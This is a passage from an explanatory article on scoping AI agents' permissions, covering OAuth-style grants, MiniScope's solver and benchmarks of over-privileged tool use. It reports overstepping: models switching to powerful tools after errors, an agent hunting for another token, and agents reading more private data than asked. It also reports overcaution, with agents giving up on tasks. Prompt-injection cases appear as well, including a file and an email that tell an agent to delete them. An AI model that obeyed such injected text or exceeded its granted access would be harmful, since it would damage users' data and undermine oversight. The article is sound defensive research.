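PAuth comes closer, because it turns part of the purpose into facts that a server can verify. In the shopping task with the $80 limit, the bank accepts the payment only if signed responses from the shop show that the item was within budget and that the agent had added it to the cart. The bank can't tell whether the user wanted the item as a gift, but it doesn't need that information to approve the payment.

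It is harder to limit the purpose of a call that reads data. Someone may let an agent read their mail only to summarise it, but once the agent has the text, the mail token doesn't limit what happens to it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* proposes rules about which tool may follow another, such as forbidding the agent to publish anything after it has read mail. Such a rule limits one misuse of the data without establishing why the agent read it.

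### Did task limits reduce harm or only block calls?

A service can block many calls without preventing much harm if those calls would have failed anyway. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) separated blocked calls from prevented harm by sending the same request with different permissions.

The experiment tested five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, and the file contains an instruction to delete it. Hagverdiyev recorded the request that the model made after reading the file. He then sent that request under each of four conditions, resetting the test data before each one. One condition used a broad token, and the other three limited the agent to the action and resource that the task needed. Two of those three also checked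 who was sending the request or used a separate policy program to check it.

He calls this paired replay. It prevents one kind of token from looking safer by luck, which can happen in ordinary comparisons when a model tries to delete the file in one run but not in the next.

The models made 2,054 requests outside the task's limits. With the broad token, 1,649 of them succeeded. These made up between 8.9 and 37.8 per cent of each model's valid decisions after it read the hostile text. None succeeded with any of the three limited versions of the token.

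Task limits therefore prevented harmful effects in this experiment. In the deletion example, the file was deleted under the broad token but remained under the others. Counting blocked calls would have exaggerated the benefit, because 405 of the 2,054 requests failed even with the broad token. One model requested a calendar, `project-1`, that didn't exist. The limits didn't make the models less likely to follow hostile instructions, since every condition received the same requests.

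The zero is unsurprising, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges, because he wrote the correct limits for each task himself and the service enforced them. The extra checks showed no added benefit, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the threats those checks address, such as a stolen token.

These limits also didn't cover amounts or repetition, so the result isn't evidence for PAuth or for spending caps. In an earlier pilot, an agent duplicated a legitimate payment, and the task's limits allowed it because the action and the resource were correct. A later pilot with a payment counter never reached the limit, so it couldn't show whether counting would have helped.

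There is less evidence on whether agents can still do their jobs under such limits. The service never refused a permitted request after the models had read the hostile text. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54 to 100 per cent of cases, but this count could include models that did nothing more. In a small additional test on six AgentDojo tasks, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad token and in none of 24 with a limited one. The agent completed the user's task in only 5 runs with the broad token and 6 with the limited one, too few to compare usefulness.

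Newer models may resist these simple attacks even without a limited token. Hagverdiyev also tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse 1.3, although some runs failed for technical reasons. After reading the hostile text, neither model made a valid request outside the task's limits, in 253 decisions by Luna and 234 by Muse. The limited tokens therefore had nothing to block, and measuring their benefit for such models would require attacks that sometimes succeed.

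## Who chooses the narrow permission, and how well do they choose?

Hagverdiyev's limited tokens blocked every harmful request partly because he had written the correct limits for each task himself. In other systems, the choice falls to the developer who builds the tool, the user who sees the consent page, a program that calculates which permissions to grant, or the language model that runs the agent. The developer can read the vendor's documentation but doesn't know the task in advance. The user does, but rarely knows which API methods the task requires.

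### Developers and users

A developer usually picks the scopes before the agent has a task, so the grant has to cover whatever users might ask for later. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports six deployments with excessive permissions among connectors, the ready-made links between AI assistants and services such as Gmail.

Skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, can also be over-privileged, meaning that their actions exceed the user's task. *SkillScope* (2026) reports 6,590 such skills among 68,312, or 9.6 per cent. Because this figure counts skills by their actions, it can't be compared directly with counts of unneeded OAuth scopes.

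Someone who connects Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude through a connector can only accept or reject the set of permissions the developer chose. Once they accept, later calls go ahead without further confirmation.

Approving permissions well also requires knowledge that the consent page may not provide. For example, Microsoft's incomplete description of `Notes.ReadWrite.All` could mislead even a careful administrator. Approval records don't show how many people understood what they approved, because people who misread or ignore the page click the same button as those who understand it.

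### How MiniScope calculates a grant

MiniScope is a proxy between the agent and the user's services. The agent starts with no permissions.

1. MiniScope takes the list of scopes that authorise each method from the vendor's documentation. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, with scope s below scope t if t authorises everything that s does and more.
2. The user makes a request, and the agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make.
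3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, keeping any the user has already granted.
4. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential only if the call passes.

Step 3 needs a solver because many methods accept several scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so picking the narrowest scope for each method separately may not give the best total.

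Zhu and colleagues use an integer program, which finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. Let xₛ be 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let Sᵢ be the set of scopes that authorise call i. In the notation used earlier, the solver minimises

Σₛ |M(s)| xₛ

subject to, for every call i in the plan,

Σ xₛ ≥ 1, summed over the scopes s in Sᵢ

Each scope's weight is the number of methods it authorises, and every call must have at least one selected scope that covers it. Developers can weight scopes differently if they care more about, say, methods that change data.

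### Where the cheapest grant is too broad

Adding up the costs counts a method twice if two selected scopes both authorise it. In the toy mailbox, suppose an agent has to label mail and look up contacts. It could use `mail.manage` and `account.view` together, which both include `list` and `open`. Suppose the service also offers `account.full`, which authorises everything in those two scopes plus `send`:

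| Grant | Cost to the solver | Distinct methods |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.manage` and `account.view` | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 |
| `account.full` | 7 | 7 |

The solver would choose `account.full` and let the agent send mail, which the task doesn't require. A formula that counted each method once would avoid this mistake. It still wouldn't settle cases where neither competing footprint contains the other, because it would pick one without accounting for which risk the user minds more.

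The hierarchy also doesn't account for which data a scope covers. MiniScope ranks Google Calendar's `events.public.readonly` as broader than `events.readonly` because it authorises more methods, although it reaches only public events. For someone who wants to keep private appointments from an agent, the scope names are a better guide than the method count, though Zhu and colleagues present this as a case of names that don't reflect the real hierarchy.

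### What the solver costs and what it leaves to the user

To test MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared MiniScope's solver with language models that chose the permissions themselves. Proprietary models found the optimal permissions 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 per cent. If "optimal" means the solution to the solver's own integer program, the solver is right by definition, but the open models' scores are still poor.

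MiniScope added at most 7 per cent to the agent's running time. Using a language model to choose permissions was much slower and cost about $0.063 extra per request.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18 and 60 per cent, depending on the type of user. That is better than confirming every call, but the upper end is still a lot of prompts. MiniScope also assumes that people answer the prompts correctly, which the simulation couldn't test.

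An example from the paper shows how much depends on that assumption. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the agent gets permission to read mail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent's new plan includes both sending and deleting. MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail. The user refuses, and the task stops.

The user in this example was expecting a request for permission to send, and might easily have approved one that also mentioned deletion. Refusing protected the email but also kept the reply from being sent. If the user had already granted full access, MiniScope wouldn't have shown a prompt, because it doesn't guard against unwanted calls within the granted scopes.

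### Models that choose from a list

Xu gave six frontier models, each from a different company, a simpler job. For each of 285 Graph tasks, the model saw a list that mixed the minimal sufficient grants with larger ones that would also work. The prompt told it to take the grant with the least additional authority. The models made 1,708 decisions:

| Result | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| The chosen grant was minimal | 99.0% |
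| No other grant on the list reached fewer endpoints | 74.1% |
| The grant was smallest on all four risk measures | 66.7% |
| Another option matched or beat it on every measure | 22.1% |

The four measures Xu used to compare competing grants are endpoints reached, endpoints that change state, services reached, and administrative functions. In the last row, the other option also had to be strictly better on at least one of these measures.

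A minimal grant can still be a poor choice, because an alternative grant that is not a subset of it may give access to far fewer endpoints and allow changes to less data.

The 66.7 per cent isn't an accuracy rate, because some lists had no grant that was smallest on every measure. In the 11.2 per cent of decisions in neither of the last two rows, the model accepted more of one risk in exchange for less of another.

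In a separate experiment with 1,176 decisions, every option was minimal. The models saw only the names of the permissions in half the decisions, and also saw how many operations each grant authorised in the other half. Seeing these counts raised the share of decisions in which they chose the narrowest grant from 54.6 to 79.9 per cent. The share of choices that another option matched or beat on every measure fell from 32.3 to 12.9 per cent.

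Showing a model the reach of each grant is therefore worthwhile, but the effect was uneven. With that information, three of the models picked the narrowest grant at least 95.9 per cent of the time, while the other three did so between 53.1 and 76.5 per cent of the time. A single number can also lead a model to focus on the wrong risk. In the BigQuery case, a model that relied on the number would choose the scope with more methods that change data.

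These models only had to choose from grants that would work. An agent that writes its own request can also ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist, and Xu had the models pick from lists so that these mistakes wouldn't affect the score. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study of this harder task, in which frontier models left out permissions the work needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to request less would therefore fix some mistakes and make others worse.

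### One request or several

MCP lets a client request more scopes as calls need them, while MiniScope requests all the scopes needed for the agent's current plan at once. Requesting scopes in small steps might leave an agent with more access than a single planned request would, because each request is chosen without considering later ones.

Choosing Google scopes one step at a time rarely leaves a workflow with a larger grant than it needs. Xu generated 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, each within one Google API. A program that took the narrowest minimal grant at each step, without looking ahead, ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 per cent of cases, depending on the workflow's length. Even a program that took the widest minimal grant at each step exceeded that minimum in only 5.5 per cent of cases.

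The result may not hold on Microsoft Graph, where competing grants are more common, and it doesn't cover tasks that span several companies' services. For Google, though, the choice between one request and several should depend on which is easier for the user to judge.

An agent that needs to read mail, check a calendar and send a reply can request these permissions separately or together. With separate requests, the user gets up to three prompts, each when the agent needs that access. If the user stops after the second, the agent never gets permission to send. A combined request needs only one prompt and shows that the agent will be able to both read and send, which separate approvals can hide. But the agent has to plan the task in advance, and a severe permission is easier to overlook in a long list.

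A reasonable compromise is to request the read-only scopes together in one prompt and ask separately before the first outward-facing scope. The second prompt should also list what the agent can already read, so the user can judge the combination.

### Models without instructions to hold back

Xu's prompt asked for the least authority, which probably helped the models reach 99.0 per cent. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose skills without that instruction and without telling them how the benchmark ranked each option's power.

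In the first test, a model read a request about email, shopping or files and picked one of 20 skills. It failed if it picked a skill more powerful than necessary or gave no usable answer. The models failed on 35.5 to 52.7 per cent of 600 requests. In the second test, the model received the right skill, with its limits written out, and chose from all the tools in that area. The models failed on 45.2 to 66.6 per cent of 1,543 requests.

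The rates depended heavily on the type of request:

| Choice | Type of request | Failure rates across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The necessary authority is fairly explicit | 3.3–16.7% |
| Skill | The wording implies a broader scope than necessary | 75.3–87.3% |
| Tools | The right tools are straightforward | 4.5–50.9% |
| Tools | A broader tool is more convenient | 75.0–97.8% |
| Tools | The request is close to the skill's limits | 71.1–96.0% |

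The second test counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privilege, even one no more powerful than the tools in the set, so some failures may be harmless extras. The first test doesn't have this problem because it compares the levels of the skills. But a user whose wording implies a broad scope may sometimes want one.

Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce the limits, because the models often ignored limits they had just read. The conclusion is sound even if the strict scoring inflates the rates.

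### What agents do after an error

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) let agents act over up to five turns. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios with six simulated tools each. All six can do the job, but three have broader powers. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal HR process or by writing directly to the company's database. The first call to each of the three narrower tools returns a temporary error.

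Six of the eleven models, in more than 30 per cent of scenarios, used a powerful tool before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Tool errors caused most of GPT-5.2's lapses. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another token after its credentials didn't match.

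Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop them from choosing more powerful tools than they needed. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the rate at which the model chose unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. This isn't very surprising, because the requests in ToolPrivBench aren't harmful. Training aimed at the choice of tools worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0 per cent.

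Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark on eight models, labeling each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also measured how often agents try all three ordinary tools once and then switch to a powerful one, when a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. The original score doesn't count this as over-privileged.

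The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show why this matters:

| Help given to the model | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without one | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly because the model tried more of the ordinary tools before it switched to a powerful one. The instruction did more to prevent the switch, probably because it also told the model to retry. Using both more than doubled the share of tasks that the model finished without a powerful tool, but lowered the share it finished overall by about 5.5 percentage points.

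An agent can also have a low rate of over-privilege because it gives up. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5 per cent of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many owners would prefer that to an unapproved change in the database, but it leaves the task for someone else to finish. The instruction raised the completion rate to 32.0 per cent.

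*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that tests of least-privilege systems also measure wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users. Without these measurements, a system that refused every call would get a perfect score.

### Vague requests

The user's wording can affect how much an agent reads, even when the task stays the same. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fetch more private data than a request requires, such as a transaction history when the user asked only for a balance. They wrote 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. Each task had precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools.

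On average, the seven models called 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They stayed close to the minimum for precise requests but called 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones.

People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71.2 per cent unwanted, 17.0 per cent neutral and 11.8 per cent wanted. They wanted 15.6 per cent of the extra calls made for vague requests and none of those made for precise ones. A vague request therefore gives an agent only slightly more reason to read extra data.

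Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce it:

- **A list of permitted tools in the prompt:** When the list contained exactly the necessary tools, the models called 0.96 times the minimum number and included 95 per cent of the tools they needed.
- **Asking the user to clarify:** This reduced the ratio to 1.09, but the agents called only 74 per cent of the necessary tools. The benchmark counts a question as making no call, so in real use much of this cost would be an extra prompt and not a failed task.
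- **Making the model justify its calls:** On moderate and vague requests, justification alone raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42. When the model also had to remove unjustified calls, the ratio fell to 1.68, while the share of necessary tools it called fell from 94 to 89 per cent.

The permission list worked well only when it was exact. When the researchers added unneeded tools to it, the models made extra calls roughly in proportion. Unlike IFTTT, a fixed program that never used its spare permission to delete files, an agent with that permission may well use it.

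Someone still has to write the exact list, and MiniScope can't do that alone, because it calculates the narrowest grant for the agent's plan. If the user asks for a balance and the agent also plans to fetch the transactions, it will choose the narrowest scopes that cover both. If the bank has a separate scope for transactions, the user will see it in the prompt and can object. If one scope covers both, the prompt will look the same whether or not the agent plans to read the transactions.
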